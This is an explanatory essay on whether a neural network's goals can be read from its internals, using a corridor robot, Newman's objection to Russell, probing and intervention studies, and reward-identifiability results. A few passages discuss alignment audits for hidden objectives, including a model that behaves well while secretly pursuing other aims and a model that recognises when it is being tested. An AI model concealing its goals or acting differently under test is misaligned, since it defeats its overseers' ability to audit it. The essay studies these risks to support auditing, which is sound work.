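# Whether a Model's Goals Can Be Read from Its Internals: Rival Objectives That Fit the Same Representation

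## What it means for a neural network to represent a goal

In research on artificial neural networks, a goal representation is an internal state or structure that stands for what a system is trying to bring about and helps select its actions. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by numerical connections, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network scores well on some measure. Each input then produces a pattern of activity in the units, called activations. Engineers choose the measure but do not write a goal into the weights, so any goal the network learns may not match the one they intended.

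Researchers in interpretability, the field that explains AI systems by their inner workings, would like to identify a network's goals by examining its internals. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that safety researchers need to know a system's goals as well as the concepts active in it. But one internal structure can fit several goals, and goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation may lead to opposite actions in a new one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

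### A robot in a corridor

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, takes in the result and acts again. One example is a small robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. At each step it moves one cell west or east. In every training run, a charger stands in cell 5, beside the east wall.

The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. After training, the policy here is to go east. An objective is a standard that ranks outcomes, such as "be near the charger". The same policy can serve many objectives, so the common practice of inferring an objective from a policy is unreliable.

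A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and training pushes the network towards policies that collect a large total. Suppose the engineers give the robot 1 for reaching the charger, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the network need not contain a copy of it or end up with an objective that matches it.

A Q-function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from taking a particular action in a particular state. Most set-ups shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so faster success counts for more. With a factor of 0.9 per step, going east from cell 3 is worth 0.9, since the reward arrives one step after the first move. Going west from cell 3 and then doubling back is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Arghal and colleagues describe a language model's movement through a walled grid in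 the same terms, as a Markov decision process. This standard formal model of such tasks consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change states, rewards and a discount factor.

The training distribution is the range of situations that occur in the network's training, along with how often each occurs. A situation unlike those is off-distribution, as a corridor with the charger in cell 2 would be for this robot.

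Suppose a researcher examines the trained network and finds a unit, the value unit, that outputs 0.2 for cell 1, 0.4 for cell 2, 0.6 for cell 3, 0.8 for cell 4 and 1.0 for cell 5. The network computes this number for the cells on either side of the robot and moves towards the cell with the higher number. The goal "be near the charger" fits the numbers exactly, because each is 1 minus 0.2 for every step from that cell to the charger. "Be near the east wall" fits equally well, because the charger is in the last cell before the wall.

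These are rival objectives, and they assign different values to the cells once somebody moves the charger to cell 2. The charger objective now gives 1.0 to cell 2 and 0.6 to cell 4, so a robot in cell 3 would go west under it. The wall objective gives 0.4 and 0.8, so the robot would go east. The five numbers from training don't determine which way the robot will go. This problem has occurred in experiments, where trained agents learned the wrong one of two such goals.

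### Why look inside at all

In the training corridor, a charger-seeker and a wall-seeker make identical moves, so they can't be told apart by watching them there. In more capable systems, the resemblance might be deliberate. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare this case to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly working to gain power, doing "the right thing for the wrong reasons". They define an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing undesired objectives. More broadly, an audit looks for unintended goals or behaviours. Auditors may have access to a model's internals (white-box) or only to its inputs and outputs (black-box).

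An agent that keeps failing to reach a target may lack the goal, or it may just be bad at the task. Arghal and colleagues list this ambiguity among the weaknesses of purely behavioural tests.

Marks and colleagues say that a language model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings it did not encounter in training. Their definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally. By that standard, one could learn the corridor robot's objective by moving the charger and watching what the robot does. The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when nobody can stage the situation that would reveal its objective, because the situation is too dangerous or too rare, or because the model might recognise the test.

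Colognese (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, argued that an overseer who could robustly detect and interpret all of a system's internal objectives, in training and in use, would know whether the system was misaligned, and could then intervene or feed the finding back into training. Colognese defined an internal objective as the criterion a system's action-selecting machinery uses to pick actions that lead to a target outcome. This was a research plan, and Colognese acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools, but the plan depended on the criterion having a recognisable form.

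### Three forms a goal might take

One form is a variable that specifies a target. A thermostat with a dial is a simple example. One stored quantity represents the desired temperature, the rest of the mechanism compares the room's temperature with it, and turning the dial changes the temperature the device maintains. Chalmers credits even a thermostat with a goal in a thin sense, without suggesting that it has a mind. The robot would have a goal of this kind if some of its units represented the charger's position and the rest of the network steered towards whatever position those units represented.

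A goal might instead exist as a value estimate that ranks options, like the robot's value unit. In many chess engines, an evaluation function gives each position a number, and a search picks moves that lead to high ones. The robot's network need not contain a label for a charger or a wall, so an observer has to infer the target from where the numbers peak. Chalmers distinguishes states active at a given moment, which a network encodes in its activations, from standing states, which it encodes in its weights. A goal of this sort involves both. The 0.8 in cell 4 is a temporary activation, while the rule that produces it, and would produce some number in corridors the robot has never entered, lies in the weights.

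A network might also have a standard that is spread through its weights, with no separate state for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a chess programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but Dennett reported that nothing in the program had that content.

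Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how a chess program can bring its queen out early without representing that as a goal. Suppose the program considers its pieces from the lowest rated upwards and reaches the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Suppose its scoring also favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening. The lesser pieces then score badly, so the program moves its queen. Opponents who have learned to draw the queen out may also be part of the cause. Cummins compares this to route directions made up of lefts, rights and a count of houses. They lead a driver to a house without stating where it is, and the only way to tell whether two such sets of directions end at the same house is to follow them, on the ground or on a detailed map.

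If a robot's weights made it output "east" for every input, "be near the charger" and "be near the wall" would both summarize its habits, and a search of its internals would find no state that represents a goal.

It is hard to say how common this is in real networks. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at predicting which task each network had learned, and the paper concludes that networks do not directly encode goals. That conclusion seems too strong, because the networks sorted points into classes and did not act on anything, so "goal" here means little more than "task". The classifier was also given only the weights, whereas a named target or a value estimate would show up while the network is running.

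### Finding structure and testing it

Much of the evidence that networks represent anything consists of matching patterns. A structural representation is a set of internal states whose relations mirror relations among the things represented. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that each fire most when the rat is in a certain spot. Neurons for adjacent spots have strong excitatory links, so the links between neurons mirror which places are near each other. The robot's five values are a smaller example, since their order matches the order of the cells.

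Williams warns, however, that such correspondences are easy to find, because almost any structure corresponds to a great many others. This objection goes back at least to Newman in 1928. Philosophers who hold this view of representation therefore also require the system to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. The value unit meets this requirement under both descriptions. The robot steers by the unit, and in training, steering by nearness to the wall explains its arrival at cell 5 just as well as steering by nearness to the charger.

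Researchers find structure of this kind mostly with probes, which are small models trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues probed a language model as it moved through a grid and recovered a coarse map of the model's position and the goal's. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not how the network uses it. A probe could find a charger's location as easily in a robot built to avoid chargers as in one built to seek them. Similarly, Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

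Colognese ran into this problem in a first trial of the 2023 agenda, on networks that guide a mouse through a maze. In a network trained to reach cheese, probes could still recover the cheese's location from the later layers, where one would expect the network to choose an action. They were much worse at locating a red gem that was irrelevant to the task. But the method could not distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese". It also failed for a network trained to head for the top-right corner, because every network tested carried information about that corner. A fixed east wall would pose much the same problem.

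An intervention goes further than a probe by changing a network's activity or weights to see how this affects its behaviour. In the best-known case, which Chalmers describes, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to decode the board from its activity. When experimenters altered the activity so that a black tile decoded as white, the network chose moves that suited the white tile.

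The work that comes closest to fulfilling the 2023 hope combines both tools. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model programming jobs with several listed sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output encodes the sub-task the model is about to carry out. They fed that output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. Descriptions taken three tokens (word fragments) before the relevant code began matched what the model then wrote more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transplanted the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model performed the same operation, in different code, in about 87 per cent of cases.

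That is a goal representation by most standards, and close to a named target. It is odd, though, because the model apparently works out the sub-goal repeatedly from the instructions and the code so far, rather than storing it as it writes. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads drew from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time. Blinding the original 122 heads did little harm, since other heads could do the same work. The bigger limitation for anyone worried about corporate spies is that the prompt spelled out every sub-task, so researchers can read from the heads which instruction comes next, but not why the model follows instructions.

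### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A reading of an internal structure says which objective the structure represents. When two readings both fit, there are two possible explanations, which philosophers distinguished in an argument about translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since one is never present without the other. Quine held that no fact about the speaker settles which meaning is correct.

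Noam Chomsky objected that this is normal in science, where rival theories can always fit the same data and nobody concludes that there is no truth about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. The choice between readings is underdetermined if the available evidence does not settle which one is right. It is indeterminate if the rival readings would all still fit once every physical fact was fixed, so that there is no fact about which is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought it trivial to prove that the reference of single words is indeterminate, but he became less committed to the claim about whole sentences and called it a "conjecture" in late works.

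*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, extends this worry to AI. It challenges Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. It argues that if incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can each satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique record to recover, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract calls this radical underdetermination, but the claim that there is no unique set to find is one of indeterminacy. That claim is conditional on interpretation fixing a system's attitudes, and the abstract leaves open that stricter constraints could restore a single answer.

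The corridor illustrates both problems. As long as the charger has never left cell 5, the choice between charger and wall is underdetermined, and the remedy is to move the charger and see what the robot does. But if the robot senses only the number of the cell it is in, it will still drive to cell 5 after someone moves the charger to cell 2. One observer could say that its objective was the wall all along, and another that its objective is the charger, which it wrongly takes to be in cell 5. Neither moving the charger again nor examining a complete list of the weights would settle which observer is right. Something else, such as the robot's training history, may make one of them right, but if nothing does, the goal is indeterminate.

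If a model's goal is underdetermined, an auditor should gather more evidence, especially from situations where the rival goals would lead to different actions. If the goal is indeterminate, gathering more evidence to find the one true goal is wasted effort, and the auditor should instead work out what the system will do according to all the remaining interpretations. Mistaking underdetermination for indeterminacy is probably the worse error, because the auditor would give up on a question that one more test could have answered.

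## How two different objectives can fit the same internal structure

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people know the structure of the physical world and nothing else about it. Whatever makes us hear notes of different pitch must form a series, for example, but we can't know what the members of the series are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman objected that if we know only the structure of the physical world, we know almost nothing about it.

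Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is otherwise nothing like knowing someone.

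Suppose four people form a ring, each knowing two of the others, and you are told only that *some* relation gives another collection the same ring structure. Any four objects fit this description. For example, you can pair each of four coins with a different person and define a relation that holds between two coins exactly when their partners know each other. The coins then form a ring. You have therefore learned only how many objects the collection contains.

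Newman showed that the problem remains even if bare lists of pairs, like the one relating the coins, don't count as real relations. Once the objects have names, someone can usually find a relation that has the required pattern and is more than a list. Newman's example was "denoted by letters of different alphabets". Russell would then have to say that some relations are important and others trivial. But if nobody knows anything about the relations except their pattern, nothing can show which ones are important.

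*The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, by Demopoulos and Friedman, reprints much of the letter in which Russell conceded Newman's objection. Russell wrote that his claims about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial". He added that he had not really meant them, because he had always assumed that people could perceive at least one relation linking events they perceive to events they don't. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that this assumption was enough to escape the objection. Newman had suggested a similar solution, that a claim about structure is substantial when it concerns a definite relation we already know in some other way. Hilary Putnam later used an argument similar to Newman's objection, about the models of a theory, against some realist views of truth and reference.

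### The same argument with values

A researcher who finds ranked states in a network but doesn't know what they stand for is in the position Russell described. Let v(s) be the number the network gives to an internal state s. A reading of these states consists of a matching m, which assigns each state an outcome in the world, and an objective u, which gives each outcome a number. The reading fits if u(m(s)) = v(s) for every state.

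Let π be any reshuffling of the outcomes, and let π⁻¹ be the reshuffling that undoes it. Replace the matching with m′(s) = π(m(s)), and adjust the objective to suit, so that u′(x) = u(π⁻¹(x)). Then

u′(m′(s)) = u(π⁻¹(π(m(s)))) = u(m(s)) = v(s).

The new reading fits exactly as well as the old one but assigns the network a different objective. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap likewise noticed in 1928, in a passage that Demopoulos and Friedman quote, that if you reshuffle the basic elements of a system and carry its relations along, the new relations have the same structure as the originals.

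The corridor robot's value unit has five states, one for each cell, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match states to cells, each with its own objective. One of them swaps cells 2 and 5, so the state with value 1.0 stands for cell 2 and the objective ranks the cells 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 from best to worst. Newman's trick with the alphabets also works for this arbitrary-looking ranking. If suitable numbers were painted on the floor, the objective would be to stand on the highest number possible.

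The five numbers are still informative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes the claim that some relation exists, which specifies only the number of objects, from knowledge of a particular structure up to isomorphism, which is far from trivial. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) similarly argues that Newman never showed that structural knowledge is uninformative. Someone who knows only the robot's values knows that it grades five options in equal steps, but not what the options are.

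### The mirror reading

If the researcher also knows which internal states are one move apart, they can rule out all but two of the 120 matchings, because only two keep neighbouring cells together. One is the original, and the other is the mirror reading, in which the state for cell i stands for cell 6 − i. The mirror reading reverses the ranking of the cells, so the state with value 1.0 now stands for cell 1, and the objective becomes "be near the west wall".

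de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked through a similar corridor for a different purpose. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five cells, and has to carry its goal over from the old model to the new one. de Blanc had a program search for a pair of translations between the models, one in each direction, that would let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The labels on the cells played no part. In the best of ten runs, the ends matched up with the ends, the new middle cell split about evenly between the two old middle cells, and the translated goal gave 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to the rest.

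The translation between the two models could have been reversed left to right, but de Blanc prevented this by holding the agent's sensors and moves fixed. In both models, the agent can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and "left" and "right" are the same commands. If someone had swapped those labels too, the reversed translation would have scored just as well.

The robot's sensors rule out the mirror reading in the same way. The value unit outputs 1.0 when the network evaluates cell 5, where the robot ends every run, and 0.2 for cell 1. A researcher can observe this directly because both the network and the corridor can be inspected, whereas Russell's perceiver had access to only one side of the match. To keep the mirror reading, an interpreter would also have to claim that the robot mistakes each end of the corridor for the other.

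"Charger" and "east wall" both pass this check. Both objectives assign 1.0 to cell 5, one because the charger is there and the other because the cell is at the east wall. If i is the cell being valued and c is the charger's cell, the charger objective gives 1 − 0.2 × |i − c| and the wall objective gives 0.2 × i. The two are equal for every i when c is 5, and training covered only those five of the 25 combinations of i and c. Any rule that gives the right values for those five fits, whatever it gives for the other twenty, so there are unlimited rival objectives. One of them is "be near the charger if it is in cell 5, and otherwise be near the west wall".

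Rival objectives therefore have two sources, relabelling and coincidence. Relabelling can produce rivals no matter how much data there is, but a researcher can rule these out by tying internal states to the inputs that produce them. Rivals that come from coincidence remain after that step, because the features they depend on always occurred together in training.

Coincidence matters more for audits than a wholesale reshuffling of meanings. Reshuffling is seldom a serious worry because an auditor can normally see what goes into a model and what comes out, but nobody can list everything that happened to go together in the training data. In Williams's example, a language model asked for the capital of Poland answers "Warsaw", which is both the true answer and the most likely next word. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people had not yet heard, the true answer and the likely one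 would differ, and the model's answer could match only one of them.

### Why a new label cannot change what a network does

It is puzzling how the labels "charger" and "wall" can lead to different behaviour, since both refer to the same states in the same network. With its weights fixed, a network gives one probability distribution over outputs for each input, and renaming a unit changes none of its weights.

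Two objectives can fit the same internal structure and still favor different actions, so an observer should predict different behavior depending on which one they accept. With the charger in cell 2, the two objectives lead to opposite predictions for a robot in cell 3. The robot's network determines what it does, and at least one of the predictions will be wrong.

The wiring from the inputs to the value unit decides which. Suppose that the unit receives only the number of the cell and multiplies it by 0.2. Or suppose that it receives only the distance to the charger, or that it computes both values and averages them. All three versions produce the same five numbers in training. With the charger in cell 2, they produce these:

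| How the unit computes its value | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the cell number | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| From the distance to the charger | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| As the average of the two | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

From cell 3, the first robot goes east and the second goes west. The third gets a value of 0.7 on both sides, because any step between the charger and the wall moves it closer to one and farther from the other. It follows neither objective, even though both matched its behavior perfectly in training.

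A network this small is the best case for looking inside, because a researcher could trace the wiring and predict all of this without moving the charger. Even then, the tracing may only reveal another quantity that happens to match the distance to the charger. If the robot detects the charger by a green light on its casing, the unit may be measuring the distance to the nearest green light.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also treat the choice between readings as a matter of prediction. They imagine a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to judge whether both pairs match or neither does. The child succeeds, and we suppose that some internal state stands for "these two are the same". It might stand for sameness in general, or only for sameness of facial expression. Replacing the faces with arrows that point up or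 down would distinguish the two readings. If the child then fails, the state represented sameness within a limited domain at best.

### Three classes of rivals

Some rival objectives differ only in description. "Be near the charger" and "keep the distance to the charger small" rank every possible outcome the same way. The mirror reading is also just a different description if someone swaps "east" and "west" everywhere, including in the names of the sensors and moves, because it then describes the same robot in different notation. Some changes to a reward function are similarly harmless because they don't change any recommended action. No experiment can distinguish between rivals like these, and it doesn't matter which one an auditor chooses.

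Other rival objectives, such as "charger" and "wall", recommend the same actions throughout training but different actions in some situations outside it. With the charger in cell 2, the robot's first move would distinguish the two if it started in cell 3 or 4, but not if it started in cell 1, where both recommend going east.

The robot's behaviour in training has already ruled out the remaining rivals. If the sensors and moves keep their usual names, the robot should go west from cell 3 under the mirror reading, but it always goes east. This counts against the mirror reading only if the robot is competent and knows where it is, but an auditor can discard that reading unless there is some sign that the robot is confused.

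Internal evidence can rule out more of the 120 possible rankings of the cells than behaviour can. The robot compares only the cells on either side of it, so its eastward moves show that it ranks cell 3 above cell 1, cell 4 above cell 2, and cell 5 above cell 3. Ten rankings satisfy those conditions. Some put cell 4 above cell 5, a preference that never shows in training because the robot never has to choose between those two cells. It would show if someone offered to carry the robot to either one. The value unit's numbers, together with a record of which cell each belongs to, leave only one of the ten rankings, and "charger" and "wall" both give that ranking in training.

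### Counting only the relations that do some work

Carnap responded to his own reshuffling by admitting only "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural or that people can experience, and he treated foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this and side with Newman, who had already dismissed the idea that importance could be a basic, unanalysable quality of things. Their complaint is fair, since calling foundedness logical doesn't explain which relations qualify.

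Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, credit Carnap with a more useful version, in which shared structure can ground content if the system uses the relations. They compared how 14 language models arrange words with brain scans of people taking in the same words. After they fitted a map from the scans to a model's word space, the correct word was among the ten nearest candidates up to about a quarter of the time, against less than one per cent by chance. They argue that Newman's objection doesn't apply to this result, because they specified in advance the relation to compare in the brain and the model, namely which words are nearest neighbours. This answers the charge of triviality, since the match could have failed, but it doesn't show that either the brain or the model uses the distances between words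 for anything.

Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams splits "doing some work" into two tests. A relation passes the first, causal sensitivity, if the system's processing responds to it. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match something in the animal's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. A relation passes the second, success relevance, if its match with something outside the system helps explain why the system succeeds. Distances among states in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

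These tests rule out many rivals. In the corridor, they rule out the asteroids and any unit whose numbers are ordered but don't affect steering. They also rule out the mirror reading, because steering towards the west wall would never bring the robot to cell 5. "Charger" and "wall" both still pass. Artiga (2026) doubts that the concept of structural representation can fill the role that recent theories give it, even when use is part of the definition.

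Researchers usually show that a relation affects a network's output by intervening on it. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with the activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under a hypothesised algorithm. This requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights scored 100 per cent on interventions for a task that requires working out which person in a sentence is the recipient.

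This is much like Newman's result, with interventions added. The problem does not arise if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the space of activity but not bend it. This restriction serves the purpose Carnap intended for foundedness, and it too needs a defence. One piece of evidence for it is that Sutter and colleagues could reach a perfect match with simpler maps as training went on. A simple map that works, unlike the mere existence of a map, seems to reflect something the network has learned.

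Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm. They think good mappings differ from the rest in how well they predict new cases. A mapping onto variables the network relies on gives more reason than a contrived one to expect that the network will treat an unfamiliar input as the algorithm would. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers after the currency has changed. But they also warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow range of inputs that researchers used to find it. For example, a "distance to charger" variable found in corridors where the charger always stands in cell 5 might not exist in corridors where the charger is elsewhere.

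### Richer structure

Looking for structure with fewer symmetries also reduces the number of rival readings. The mirror reading is possible because a straight corridor looks the same from either end. Adding an alcove two cells deep beside cell 2 gives the layout arms of one, two and three cells that meet at cell 2. Any rearrangement of the seven cells now separates some neighbours, so the mirror reading can be ruled out without consulting the sensors.

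Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested this idea on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network has ten output neurons, one per digit. Lässig shuffled them, measured how similar each pair's incoming weights were, and searched the 3,628,800 possible orderings for the one whose pattern of similarities came closest to the average pattern of five networks with known labels. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because swapping them leaves their similarity unchanged. With all ten, it identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. It identified only 38 per cent in networks trained without dropout, although these classified digits about equally well. The ambiguity of a network's structure can thus depend on details of training that its performance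 doesn't reveal.

Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks, the structure alone completely determines what each neuron represents. That seems too strong, because the labels came from the five reference networks. The experiment shows that networks trained on the same digits develop the same pattern, so a label known for one can be applied to another. Lässig grants that the method depends on this kind of context, but considers the limit practical rather than fundamental. To use the method on goals, researchers would need reference networks whose goals they already knew.

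Richer structure also doesn't help separate features that always occur together in training. If every image of a 7 in the training set had a smudge in one corner, the neuron for "7" would also be the neuron for "smudge", with the same similarities to the other nine. Likewise, the alcove rules out the mirror reading, but the charger is still beside the east wall, so the structure fits either one as the goal.

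## What a value function inside an agent reveals about its reward function

An auditor who could read the corridor robot's value unit for all 25 combinations of cell and charger position would know whether it tracks the charger or the wall. Now suppose an auditor could read an agent's entire Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for every action in every state, including states that never came up in training, and also knew exactly how each action changes the agent's surroundings. It seems they could then work backwards from the values to the reward function.

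Knowing an agent's Q-function would only partly reveal its reward function. Different reward functions can produce the same Q-function, and some of them make different actions optimal once the environment changes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which reward functions are compatible with a given Q-function, and did the same for policies and several other objects. They were studying reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from data such as an expert's demonstrations, but the same mathematics applies if the data come from inside an agent.

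### Ambiguity and ambiguity tolerance

Let f be a procedure that computes something, such as a Q-function or a policy, from a reward function in a fixed environment. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), nobody can tell R₁ from R₂ by looking at the result, however precisely they measure it. Skalse and colleagues group all possible reward functions by the result they give, and call this grouping the invariance partition of f. An auditor who sees the result for the true reward function learns only which group that function belongs to. The remaining uncertainty is called the ambiguity of the data.

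Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to the auditor's question. Let g be the procedure that computes that answer, such as the best action in each state. Then g tolerates the ambiguity of f if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The ambiguity tolerance of g is its invariance partition, which groups together the reward functions that lead to the same answer. For example, if the data didn't show whether rewards were in dollars or cents, an auditor could still work out the best actions but not the Q-values.

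Anything computed from a Q-function, including a policy, leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous as the Q-function does. An auditor who can read the Q-function is therefore better placed to infer the reward function than one who can only watch the agent act.

### Two changes that can go unnoticed

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward from one point in a run to another. It replaces R₁ with

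R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it gives 0 to states that end the run. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. After discounting, the gain and the loss cancel, so the total for a whole run changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

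In the corridor, with its discount factor of 0.9, going east from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and going west about 0.73. If cell 3 has a potential of 0.5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering cell 3 adds 0.45 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 0.5. Going east is then worth 0.4 and going west about 0.23. Both values have dropped by 0.5, so east is still better by the same margin.

The cancellation doesn't depend on where actions lead, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics (any rule for how actions change states). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the stronger result that two reward functions rank all probability distributions over runs in the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

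The discount factor has to stay the same, though. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent can go from start to finish directly or through a middle state. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it has no net effect, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. With a factor of 0.5, the same changes add 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 to the value of the detour, which may be enough to make it the better route.

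Skalse and colleagues also introduced a change that they call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several next states, redistribution moves reward between those states but keeps the action's average reward the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)] for every s and a.

Here S′ is a next state drawn at random according to the dynamics τ(s, a), and E is the average over such draws. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for impossible transitions, which have probability zero. Unlike potential shaping, it is harmless only under the training dynamics. If the probabilities in τ change, two reward functions that had equal averages may no longer have them.

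### What values and policies settle

A Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)],

where V(S′) is the value of the next state. For an optimal agent, that is just the highest Q-value available there. An auditor who has the Q-function and the dynamics can therefore compute the second term and subtract it, which leaves E[R(s, a, S′)], the average reward for the action. Skalse and colleagues proved that the Q-function determines the reward function up to redistribution, so it fixes these averages and nothing finer. The same holds for the Q-function of any given policy, and for the soft Q-function, a variant for agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices random.

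In the corridor, each move leads to a single cell, so the average reward for a move is the reward itself. The auditor could recover the reward for every move the robot can make, but not for impossible ones, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5.

A policy contains less information about the reward function than a value function does. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where β sets how strongly the agent favours them. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values, which potential shaping doesn't change. With β = 10, the robot in cell 3 goes east about 85 per cent of the time, whether or not cell 3 has a potential of 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore determines the reward function only up to redistribution and potential shaping together.

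The set of optimal policies also doesn't show how much better the optimal actions are than the others. It determines the reward function only up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if some function Ψ of the states satisfies E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ serves as the new value function and can take any values as long as the same actions remain optimal.

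| What the auditor knows | What it shows about cell 3 | What can still vary in the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| The Q-function | East is worth 0.9, west about 0.73 | Redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy (β = 10) | East about 85 per cent of the time | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | East is best | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

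All three are enough to work out the best actions as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

Skalse and Abate note that every Q-function corresponds to some reward function, so the calculation returns one even if the network's values are poor estimates. Suppose the robot's network overestimates the value of going east from cell 3 as 1.0 instead of 0.9, and gets cell 4 right. The auditor would subtract 0.9 and conclude that the robot gets a reward of 0.1 for entering cell 4. The auditor would need other evidence to tell an odd reward from a mistake or from an unusual way of making decisions.

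### When the odds change

Redistributing reward among an action's possible next states can leave the Q-function unchanged. In one example, action a leads to state s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each, action b gives a reward of 0.5 for certain, and the run ends after either action. Reward function 1 gives 1 for arriving in either state, while reward function 2 gives 3 for s₁ and −1 for s₂. Action a is worth 1 under both, so the two reward functions give the same Q-function and the same best action.

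Now suppose s₂ becomes 90 per cent likely. Action a is still worth 1 under reward 1, but under reward 2 it is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6, so b is the better choice. The best action under reward 2 changes once the probability of s₂ passes 62.5 per cent.

Many other reward functions also fit the original values, since any that assigns 1 + d to s₁ and 1 − d to s₂ has the right average. If the probability of s₂ changes to p, the value of a becomes 1 + d(1 − 2p). Unless p is 0.5, this can be any number, depending on d.

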